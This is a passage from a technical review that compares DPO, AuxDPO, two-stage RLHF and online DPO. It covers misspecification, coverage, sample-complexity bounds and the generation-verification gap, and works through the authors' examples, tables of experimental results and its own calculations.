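The reference policy is uniform over three responses, so global coverage holds with a constant of 3, which is about the best possible. The data also include all three pairs of responses. DPO still fails, and Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't sufficient.

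This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Song and colleagues proved for DPO, because that guarantee is useful only when the error in the implicit reward is small. Here the average squared error is 2 when A–C comparisons dominate, and it is at least 0.5 for every $\theta$. Multiplying the coverage constant of 3 by the square root of 2 gives about 4.2, which is more than the range of the rewards (own calculation).

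### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an auxiliary variable $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response. Training minimises the usual loss over both $\theta$ and $\delta$, and afterwards the developer keeps the policy and discards $\delta$. Without a constraint, $\delta$ could explain all the votes by itself and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

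$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] = 0.$$

The left side is the gradient of the expected reward at the reference, with $\delta$ as the reward. Setting it to zero restricts $\delta$ to rewards that wouldn't affect RLHF near the reference, because small changes within this policy class don't change their expected value to first order.

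In the example, the constraint gives A and B the same $\delta$. Let $c$ be its value relative to C. The total reward is then $\beta\theta + c$ for A and $-\beta\theta + c$ for B, and the true values are 1 and 2. The solution is $c = 1.5$ and $\beta\theta = -0.5$, which is the RLHF approximation. It fits every pair exactly, so the counts no longer affect the solution (own calculation).

Their Proposition 9 guarantees that for a large enough $\beta$, the $\theta$ from AuxDPO is within any chosen tolerance of the RLHF optimum. As stated, this also holds for DPO, because a large $\beta$ keeps every solution near the reference. At $\beta = 100$, DPO with only A–C comparisons gives $\theta = 0.01$ and RLHF gives $\theta = -0.005$. The proof controls the error in the implicit reward, which is a more useful quantity. The implicit rewards from DPO and RLHF remain 1.5 apart at any large $\beta$ (own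 calculation).

On the three-response problem, AuxDPO reached $\theta = -0.50$ with both the 5, 5, 50 mix and the equal one, for an expected reward of 2.20. IPO moved only to 0.10 on the unequal mix and −0.10 on the equal one, so it was also sensitive to the mix. DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability, also moved to 0.10 on the unequal mix.

The reported DPO and IPO values match their losses at $\beta = 1$, which is not large. The exact RLHF optimum at $\beta = 1$ is about −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42, so AuxDPO moves only halfway to it. The approximation is much better at $\beta = 10$, where it gives −0.050 and the exact value is −0.053 (own calculation).

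### Results on language models

Gopalan and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models and tested how often each scored the preferred response above the rejected one. They used RewardBench v2, a benchmark for reward models, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in which the correct answer counts as preferred. In the in-domain tests, they trained the models on 80% of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. In the transfer tests, they trained the models on UltraFeedback instead. The numbers are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the original model.

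| Model | Benchmark | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, transfer | AuxDPO, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench v2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench v2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
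| Qwen3-0.6B | RewardBench v2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, and its largest leads were in transfer to RewardBench v2. IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO in one comparison, the transfer of Llama-3.2-1B to MMLU-Pro, where IPO gained 14.6.

The original Llama-3.1-8B generated correct answers to 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse in some subjects, including history, where accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. After in-domain training, the overall scores were closer, at 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO.

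These gains are large, but they don't establish that misspecification was the cause. There is no two-stage RLHF run to show where AuxDPO should have ended up. The labels on MMLU-Pro are also unanimous, which the theory excludes. AuxDPO uses more memory than DPO because it needs the reference model's gradient for each response. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it used about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

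### Networks with billions of parameters

In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan argues that even a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters is far from tabular, because there are vastly more possible texts than parameters. Other work supports this. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds that the logits of language models across many texts have a low-rank structure, so they vary in far fewer ways than a full table would. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some simple pass-or-fail checks have an ideal distribution over passing texts that no model writing one token at a time can match. Researchers suspect that even checking for a particular word may be one of these.

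But the projection only involves pairs that somebody compared, and a real dataset has few of them. The UltraFeedback version has about 340,000 pairs, or 680,000 responses, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 12,000 parameters per response. In the linear approximation, if the gradients of the responses are linearly independent, small parameter changes can produce any implicit rewards on them. The policy class is then large enough for the training data, and it doesn't matter how often each pair was compared (own derivation). Yang and colleagues likewise expect only a small gap in expressiveness for overparameterised networks. Errors on other responses then depend on how the model generalises, as in the word-count example.

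The same argument applies to AuxDPO, whose practical version has one auxiliary variable per response in the data and one constraint equation per trainable parameter. If the gradients are linearly independent, the only solution is $\delta = 0$, and AuxDPO becomes DPO (own derivation). For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on each batch and deliberately keep $\delta$ away from zero. This may still help, for example by absorbing some of the push from unanimous labels, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

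The theory fits better when few parameters are trainable. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially clear in further tests that trained only the last block of the network, or only small adapters inside it, which is the pattern a misspecified policy class would produce.

The theorem of Wills and colleagues gives only limited reassurance that large networks can express the reward. Its capacity term shrinks as the product of the network's depth and width grows, but very slowly when the inputs have many dimensions. If prompt and response together have 1,000 dimensions, halving the bound on this term requires a product about $2^{250}$ times as large, even for the smoothest rewards the theorem considers (own calculation). Real networks presumably do much better than this bound.

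The other limit on the analysis is the linear approximation, which Gopalan and colleagues justify only for a sufficiently large $\beta$, without estimating how large. Some evidence on fine-tuning in general suggests the approximation can be accurate. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, and *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) measured errors between 0.0007 and 0.018 on two simple tasks, for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Neither result concerns preference training with $\beta = 0.1$, where the policy can move far from the reference.

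The approximation is also less reliable for RLHF than for DPO. For DPO, it only requires log-probabilities to be roughly linear in the parameters, and in the three-response example their differences are exactly linear. For RLHF, the expected reward must also be roughly linear, and it isn't once probabilities change by large factors. At $\beta = 0.1$ the RLHF formula gives an optimum of −5, while the exact value is about −20. The error matters little in this example because both policies answer B more than 99% of the time (own calculation).

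## A sparse reward and the number of comparisons needed

Gopalan and colleagues describe a failure in which DPO projects the reward onto too small a policy class. This failure persists even with unlimited votes. With limited votes, DPO and two-stage RLHF can also differ in how quickly they approach their optima. Shi and colleagues separate the two problems. A gap that remains with infinite data and exact optimisation depends on what the policy and the reward model can express. A finite-sample gap can appear even when both models can express the right answer, because learning it may take more votes for one model than for the other.

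### Counting parameters

Nika and colleagues study the finite-sample gap for their linear models, in which the reward has $d_R$ features and the policy has $d_P$. They measure how far a policy's expected true reward falls below the highest possible value, without subtracting the KL penalty. If we leave out logarithms and the constants for coverage, their bounds for $n$ comparisons are

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + \beta K, \qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \beta K,$$

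where $K$ is the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference. The term $\beta K$ is the cost of staying near the reference, and the other term is the estimation error. RLHF has to estimate the weights of the reward, while DPO has to estimate those of the policy.

Suppose the reward has 100 features, the policy has 10,000, $K$ is 1 and there are 100,000 comparisons. Setting all constants to one gives the following bounds (own calculation).

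| $\beta$ | RLHF bound | DPO bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. DPO does best at an intermediate $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, where its estimation error is also $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. To match RLHF's estimation error of 0.032, DPO would need 10 million comparisons, 100 times as many as RLHF, because the policy has 100 times as many features as the reward (own calculation). RLHF's bound keeps improving as $\beta$ shrinks, and Nika and colleagues suggest that it can use $\beta = 0$. This removes the penalty, so it is safe only if the comparisons cover the features well.

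They also compare the methods when $d_R$ and $d_P$ are equal. With the same features and the same $\beta$, the two classes match and both methods reach the same policy from every dataset. Neither method therefore has an advantage, although their analysis seems to favor DPO with many comparisons, because its estimation error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and RLHF when there are fewer comparisons than features. Shi and colleagues likewise note that sample complexity does not differ in this case.

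The two rates come from different proofs. The RLHF proof bounds the loss in proportion to the reward error, while the DPO proof uses the curvature of the penalised objective. For either method, the shortfall on that objective is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the optimal one. For small errors, this shortfall grows with the square of the reward error. In the example with two responses and an 80% preference, overestimating the reward difference by 0.2 gives a shortfall of 0.003, and by 0.4 gives 0.011. The faster rate therefore applies to RLHF too (own derivation). With fewer comparisons than features, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is above 1, so the bounds don't show which method is better.

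Some dependence on dimension is unavoidable. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound that depends on dimension and coverage for every method that learns only from comparisons between the base policy's responses. The bound also applies to reward models fitted to those comparisons.

Only the difference between $d_R$ and $d_P$ remains from Nika and colleagues' comparison. They expect it to be largest in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can still require a complicated policy. Writing text one token at a time is such a task.

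### How a simple reward becomes a complicated policy

Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 1 if the second token is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference model gets the second token right 90% of the time after the first token A, but only 10% of the time after B. Although the reward doesn't depend on the first token, the optimal policy favors A more than the reference model does, because starting with A makes success more likely. At $\beta = 1$, it multiplies the reference odds of A over B by $(0.9e+0.1)/(0.1e+0.9)$, or about 2.2 (own calculation).

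In general, the policy has to adjust the probability of a first token $a$ according to

$$q^*(a) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|a)}\left[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(a,b)}{\beta}\Big)\right],$$

which averages over everything that the reference might write next. A reward model can wait for the finished response and score it. DPO writes the reward as a ratio of policy probabilities, so its first-token weights must also encode the reference model's habits.

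Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem with a two-token task. The first token has a list of $d$ features, $\psi(a)$, and the whole response has another, $\psi(a,b)$. The true reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\, w\cdot\psi(a) + \beta\,\psi_1(a,b),$$

where only $k$ of the $d$ entries of $w$ are nonzero, so the reward is sparse. The last term is the first feature of the whole response. They define it as $\psi_1(b) + v\cdot\psi(a)$, where $v$ can have all its entries nonzero. Both models already know that this feature has a weight of one and only have to learn their weights for the first token.

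The reward model's input includes $v\cdot\psi(a)$, so the model only needs to learn $w$. The policy's softmax for the second token compares different choices of $b$ after the same $a$, so $v\cdot\psi(a)$ is the same for all of them and cancels. The policy must therefore account for this term in the first token, whose correct weights are $w+v$. With $w = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and $v = (0.5, -0.3, 0.8, 0.2)$, the reward model has one nonzero weight to learn and the policy has four: $(1.5, -0.3, 0.8, 0.2)$ (own calculation).

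### The error rates

To exploit sparsity, Shi and colleagues fit the reward model with an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and pushes unnecessary weights to zero. They measure the average squared error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. This error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for RLHF's reward model, but at least of order $d/n$ in the worst case for DPO's implicit reward. The table uses $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and sets all constants to one (own calculation).

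| Comparisons | RLHF, upper bound | DPO, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.010 |

Above about 14,500 comparisons, or $d^2/(k\log d)$, the upper bound on RLHF's error exceeds the lower bound on DPO's, so the theorem no longer shows that RLHF has lower error. These bounds can't show that DPO has lower error either. Under stronger conditions on the features, the standard theory of sparse regression gives RLHF a faster rate of $k\log d/n$, which would preserve its advantage for any number of comparisons.

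The lower bound for DPO also requires a minimum number of comparisons, which Shi and colleagues assume to be of order $d$. That assumption can hold only if the squared length of the feature lists grows with $d$. If their length stayed fixed, the minimum would be of order $d^2$, and the theorem would no longer separate the methods for large $d$ (own derivation).

A second theorem bounds the shortfall that these errors cause on the penalised objective. The shortfall is at most of order $(k\log d/n)^{1/4}$ for RLHF and at least of order $d/n$ for DPO, each multiplied by a constant that depends on the data. If both constants are one, DPO's lower bound exceeds RLHF's upper bound only below about 2,400 comparisons (own calculation).

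DPO and RLHF remain equivalent in this construction. Adding $v$ to the reward model's weights gives the policy's weights, so the two classes match one to one, and without the $\ell_1$ penalty both methods produce the same policy. DPO could also use the penalty, by penalizing the distance of its weights from $v$ instead of from zero, and would again match RLHF (own derivation). Shi and colleagues state their lower bound for any estimator of the DPO weights, but it can hold only for estimators that ignore $v$, which can be determined from the features.

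So the advantage comes from regularisation, as it did with unanimous labels, but this regularisation is much easier to apply to a reward model. A developer can guess that a reward depends on few features and penalise the rest. To do the same in DPO, the developer would need to know $v$, the value of the reference model's possible continuations. For real text, computing that value means averaging over every possible ending.

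### When DPO does better

Liu and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on expressiveness, data and misspecification. DPO does better in several of Shi and colleagues' examples under exact optimisation.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference is uniform. Suppose also that a linear reward model has to score C exactly halfway between A and B. Because A and B tie in the votes, the best fit gives all three the same score, and RLHF stays at the reference. An unrestricted DPO policy learns to avoid C. At $\beta = 0.1$, its penalised objective is 0.96, compared with 0.67 for RLHF (own calculation). If the same restriction applies only to the policy, RLHF does better.

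A more expressive reward model doesn't guarantee a better result. In one construction, RLHF has a larger reward class than DPO but still performs worse, because its reward model overstates the true rewards and moves the policy too far. The difference in the objective is only about 0.000005 (own calculation).

Online DPO, which collects new preferences on responses from the current policy, can beat both ordinary DPO and RLHF when the reward model and policy have the same restriction. In Shi and colleagues' example, the rewards for A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0, $\beta$ is 1, and the log-ratio gap between A and B can't exceed 4. Ordinary DPO and RLHF both stop at a gap of about 1.5, which gives A a probability of 0.59, because a wider gap would fit the preferences for B over C less well. As online DPO makes A more common, pairs of B and C become rare in its data, so it continues to the limit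 of 4 and gives A a probability of 0.87. Its expected reward is 21.0, compared with 15.8 for the other two (own calculation). The comparison favours online DPO, however, because only it receives new preferences. RLHF would reach the same policy if its reward model were refitted to those preferences.

Collecting new preferences doesn't always help. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stays at the uniform reference, with an expected reward of 8. RLHF with the true reward almost stops producing one of the two good responses in order to make C rarer, and gets an expected reward of 10.6 (own calculation). A loss on preferences discourages this because A and B win equally often when compared with each other.

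### The experiments

Shi and colleagues tested the finite-sample prediction with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model from the same fine-tuned model on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, and every model fitted at least 85% of its training pairs. As the training set shrank, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both types of label.

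This result agrees with the theorem but doesn't test the theorem's explanation. Nobody knows whether these rewards are sparse, and the paper reports no $\ell_1$ penalty for these reward models. Razin and colleagues' finding that explicit reward models make better use of hidden representations could explain the result equally well.

In further tests, a GPT-2 model trained to score harmlessness supplied the true reward. Online DPO and RLHF were trained on 10,000 prompts and evaluated on another 2,000, with three random seeds.

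| Restriction | Better method |
|---|---|
| Policy: first half of the network's blocks frozen | RLHF |
| Reward model: only the last block and output layer trained | Online DPO |
| Both | Online DPO |

With neither restriction, RLHF gained a clear advantage as the reward was scaled up from 0.4 to 4, as predicted. Online DPO approximates RLHF's objective less well when rewards are large. The RLHF runs used a regression loss on sampled pairs instead of PPO. In every test, online DPO learned from the true reward's exact preferences, so its wins over a weak reward model partly reflect better information.

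### Distance from language models

Both sets of theorems assume finitely many possible responses. This is the least serious simplification, because a length limit also makes the set of texts finite. The assumption of fixed features matters more. A log-linear policy learns only the weights of features chosen in advance, whereas fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too. Nika and colleagues also use one softmax over whole responses instead of generating them token by token. Shi and colleagues' policy generates token by token, but it stops after two tokens, and each compared response in their theorem repeats a single token.

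If every parameter counts as a feature, the bounds are useless at realistic sizes. For 8 billion parameters and the 340,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback version used earlier, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 150 (own calculation), while the rewards range only from 0 to 1. A useful bound would need a smaller effective dimension, which neither paper estimates for a language model.

The constants can also be large. Nika and colleagues limit the length of the reward's weight vector to $F$, which rules out the infinite rewards that unanimous labels would otherwise produce. Their bound for RLHF contains the factor $2 + e^{2F} + e^{-2F}$, which is 9.5 at $F = 1$ but about 22,000 at $F = 5$ (own calculation).

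Wills and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds for DPO with neural-network scores, without assuming linear features. The bounds cover how often the policy shifts towards the preferred response of a pair, relative to the reference, but not the quality of the responses it generates. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 therefore still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points (own calculation).

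## Summarisation models with matching reward and policy networks

In the two-token task, DPO and RLHF gave the same policy when the reward model had no $\ell_1$ penalty. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same set of optima on any preference dataset, however small or patchy, if the reward model and the policy come from matching classes. This is the strongest argument that the equivalence survives finite data. Yet in the paper's summarisation experiments, run under similar conditions, training on fresh samples still did better.

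### The shared-optima theorem

Every policy $\pi$ defines a reward $\log\pi(y|x)$, the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The reward class matches the policy class $\Pi$ if it consists of exactly these rewards, one for each policy in $\Pi$.

The simplest version of the theorem has no reference policy and sets $\beta$ to 1. The second stage of RLHF then maximises the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, and the entropy term is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. The offline method fits $\log\pi$ directly to the votes, as DPO does with a uniform reference. The proof has three steps.

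1. Fitting the reward model and fitting the policy minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. The best rewards are therefore the log-probabilities of the best policies.
2. For any reward $r$, the second stage finds the policy in $\Pi$ with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is proportional to $e^r$. This is the same rearrangement that gave the closed form for the optimal policy.
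3. If $r = \log\hat\pi$ for one of the best policies $\hat\pi$, then $\pi_r$ is $\hat\pi$ itself. Since $\hat\pi$ is in $\Pi$, the second stage returns it, with a divergence of zero.

Unlike Proposition 4, this version also covers policies that can't represent every distribution. It explains why RLHF made the same mistake as DPO in the one-parameter example when its reward model had the same restriction.

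A second version adds a reference policy and also assumes that $\Pi$ contains the policies that would minimise the two offline losses, with and without the reference, if any distribution were allowed. The assumption is needed because the optimal policy for the reward $\log\hat\pi$ is now proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\hat\pi$, which may lie outside $\Pi$. If the reward class consisted of DPO's implicit rewards, which already include the reference, the three steps would work for any policy class without this assumption (own derivation).

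Both versions also require that the reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss and that every stage of training reaches an exact optimum. They hold for any number of comparisons, whoever wrote the responses and whether or not the annotators' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. But if the labels for each comparison are unanimous and the network can fit them all, no optimum exists, and the two sets are equal only because both are empty (own derivation).

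### Compatibility with the coverage results

Swamy, Bagnell and Sun also co-wrote the paper by Song and colleagues, which proves that DPO needs better coverage than RLHF. The two results don't conflict, because the coverage proof bounds only the explicit reward, so its reward and policy classes don't match.

The two methods can also reach different optima in training even when they share the same set of optima, as the example with an unseen response showed. The proofs in the 2025 preprint of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* assume for simplicity that each optimum is unique, which isn't true when the data have gaps. The version submitted to ICLR 2026 proves the result for whole sets of optima.

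### Online training still did better

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They fine-tuned Pythia models on human-written summaries, then used each fine-tuned model as the starting point for both DPO and a reward model. The reward model was the same network with one linear layer added, and it learned from the same preference pairs as DPO.

The online runs also used the DPO loss, to avoid comparing different algorithms. Before the online run began, the policy generated 25 summaries for each post. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The summaries were not regenerated as the policy changed during training. GPT-4o judged the final models' summaries against human-written ones on 600 posts, and the win rates below are averages over three random seeds.

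| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO for two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO beat ordinary DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes when both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of steps. The sampling error on a single win rate is about 2 points (own calculation), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A weak baseline is also an unlikely explanation, because ordinary DPO was carefully tuned and performed better than in earlier papers.

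The result is puzzling because no person judged the new summaries. All of the reward model's information about people's preferences came from votes that DPO also used. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that passing those votes through a reward model can lose information about the annotators but can't add any.

The use of GPT-4o as judge doesn't explain the gap either. Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on their fit to the human votes, minus a KL penalty, and a round of online DPO improved the DPO model's score. This also means that ordinary DPO had not found the best policy in its class by that measure (own inference). Swamy and colleagues reply that optimisation is equally imperfect in both kinds of run, but that is hard to verify. The smaller model gained 2.5 points from a second epoch, which suggests that one epoch was too short.

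The setup also departs from the theorem because using the same network for the reward model and the policy doesn't make their classes match. The reward model scores the finished text, while the policy adds up token log-probabilities.

### The explanations they tested

Swamy and colleagues agree that DPO's failure to keep the policy near the reference explains part of the gap, but they doubt that it explains all of it. HyPO adds the missing KL penalty and still does worse than PPO, while SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues also used the same regularisation in their own online and offline runs.

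That last point holds only for the runs that started from the fine-tuned model. The runs that started from the DPO model also used it as their reference, so they could move further from the fine-tuned model. If both rounds reached the optimum for the same reward, the result would match one round with half the $\beta$ (own derivation).

The new pairs might also help computationally, by making a good policy easier to find without adding information, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added the posts from the fine-tuning dataset to the online runs, which raised the number of posts from about 93,000 to 210,000 (own calculation). The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. The additional samples barely helped, but the first 93,000 posts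 may already have provided all the computational benefit.

The human votes cover summaries from many different models, and reward models might also make better use of such varied data. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset for the 1.4B model, in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. DPO reached 56.8%, online DPO started from the fine-tuned model reached 58.8%, and online DPO started from the DPO model reached 65.2%. They emphasise the last result because a further online round still helped a lot despite the narrow data.

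The other comparison supports their view less. Between runs that started from the fine-tuned model, the online lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is within sampling error (own calculation). Much of the original lead may therefore have come from training on the model's own summaries instead of other models' summaries. However, this test also replaced the human annotators with GPT-4o, so the source of the summaries was not the only change. The 65.2% result has no second epoch of ordinary DPO to compare with.

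Swamy and colleagues also examined whether reward models generalise better. They compared an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward and with a version of the implicit reward without a reference policy. The explicit model had the highest likelihood on held-out human votes at both sizes.

| Reward | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit, no reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
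| Implicit, DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

Random guessing would give a likelihood of 0.5. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, once there were enough to choose from. However, the explicit reward models were trained with ten times DPO's learning rate and half its batch size, so they may have fitted the votes more closely for that reason. DPO worked better with the low learning rate, but it also keeps DPO's implicit rewards small, which holds the likelihood near 0.5.

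*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate on data like the training data. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and by as much as 7%. After two rounds of online training, Gemma-2B had a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval of 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

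The idea that explicit rewards generalise better is incomplete, according to Swamy and colleagues, because it doesn't explain why the same network should learn explicit rewards better than implicit ones.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Their preferred explanation is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good response can be simpler than producing one. For example, checking a finished Sudoku is easier than solving one. Similarly, the two-token task had a simple reward but a complicated optimal policy.

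The number of candidates doesn't explain the result, because matching classes contain as many rewards as policies. Swamy and colleagues add the assumption that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could express both. Under this assumption, the first stage of RLHF tends to find a simple reward. The second stage then finds the optimal policy for that reward, which may be complicated, without needing more preference votes.

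For example, suppose responses have five words from a vocabulary of 1,000, and people prefer those that contain one particular word. There are only 1,000 rewards of this kind, each with one optimal policy. If the reward model can represent only these, as few as ten votes could be enough to identify the policy. The policy could in principle give a different probability to each of the $10^{15}$ possible responses, and nothing in the DPO loss favours the 1,000 policies that correspond to a simple reward (own calculation).

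A further theorem makes the narrowing precise. If the policy class contains all the optimal policies for a set of simple rewards, then RLHF restricted to those rewards finds the same policies as fitting the votes directly over only those optimal policies. The theorem doesn't show that real reward models are simple, and it would hold equally for a badly chosen set of rewards.

Swamy and colleagues think reinforcement learning on a learned reward may be the only practical way to impose this restriction. But Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation beat DPO on TL;DR without reinforcement learning, which weakens the case that reinforcement learning is the way to use a reward model.

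### Experiments that shrink the difference

If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small reward model should be enough for a large policy. Swamy and colleagues used reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose the best of up to 25 summaries. The size of the reward model made almost no difference for either a 1.4B or a 6.9B policy, but a larger policy wrote better summaries.

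The researchers also predicted that the online advantage would disappear where judging a summary is no easier than writing one. To test this, they made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with at most 5 tokens instead of 53. With so few steps, a policy hardly has to plan ahead, so its probabilities follow almost directly from the rewards. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points compared with 9.6 for the 1.4B model on ordinary summaries.

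One experiment replaced the human votes with ROUGE-L to make judging harder. ROUGE-L measures how much of a summary's wording appears in the same order in a human-written reference summary. The reward model isn't given the reference, so it could judge perfectly only if it could infer the reference's text, and a model that could do that could also generate the text. DPO scored 0.354, a further online round lowered this to 0.352, and a second epoch of ordinary DPO raised it to 0.358.

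Both results fit the prediction but could have other explanations. The policy sampled at a low temperature, which makes it favour its most likely words, so the 25 two-word summaries probably included many duplicates. The best and worst might have differed too little to teach the policy much. In the ROUGE-L test, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 summaries by the fine-tuned model, so DPO had most of what online sampling usually provides. A reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L would also give poor labels, however easy or hard the summaries were to write. A stronger test would vary how hard the summaries are to judge while keeping the source of the pairs and the reward model's accuracy fixed.

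The explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited votes, because enough votes would determine the policy everywhere. In the 2025 preprint, Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the data and found that the online method led by a roughly constant 10 to 12 points. They suggest that reward models become more complicated as data grow but remain simpler than their optimal policies. That is possible, but it makes the prediction hard to refute with any realistic dataset. The experiment by Shi and colleagues fits the prediction better, because the explicit reward model pulled ahead as the data shrank.

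### Replies and later tests

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses without the policy learning to produce the correct ones. This challenges part of Swamy and colleagues' argument that DPO's implicit reward fits the votes less well because it has to learn something as complicated as writing.

The construction multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. If the reference model answers correctly once in a billion tries, a margin of $\delta = 0.5$ at $\beta = 0.1$ raises that probability to at most 1.5 in ten million (own calculation). The policy is still useless for generating responses, even though its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

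One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Researchers trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%, yet the policy that defines the implicit reward never generated a valid route.

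This is strong evidence that an implicit reward can rank answers well even if its policy can't generate good ones. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the implicit reward's weaker generalisation to its dependence on particular tokens. However, their theorem doesn't establish how many preference comparisons an implicit reward needs, and their experiment measures ranking, whereas Swamy and colleagues mainly want to explain the quality of the final policy. Exact RLHF with a reward margin of $\delta$ would also raise the probability of a correct answer by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ (own derivation), so on this task even a reward model that ranked answers perfectly wouldn't produce a good policy.

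The size of the judge hardly mattered for summaries, but later work suggests that it can matter for other tasks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a policy with 1.7 billion parameters improved when a 32-billion-parameter model judged its answers. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own responses gave no improvement over prompting that model to judge.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models are reliably better at checking facts than at generating them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts. It also cites earlier work that found no such gap for one model on a set of factual questions. If Swamy and colleagues' explanation is right, the benefit of a reward model should depend on what the policy has already learned, as well as on the type of task.

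*Aletheia* (2026) compares online and offline training for models that judge computer code. The online method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt. The trained judges were tested on how well they picked the best of several programs. GRPO's lead over offline DPO was 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and still 6.7 at 14 billion. The feedback came from checkable answers instead of a reward model fitted to human votes, so each new sample could bring new information. The online lead here is therefore not the puzzle that Swamy and colleagues set out to explain.

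## Training longer, and training on fresh samples

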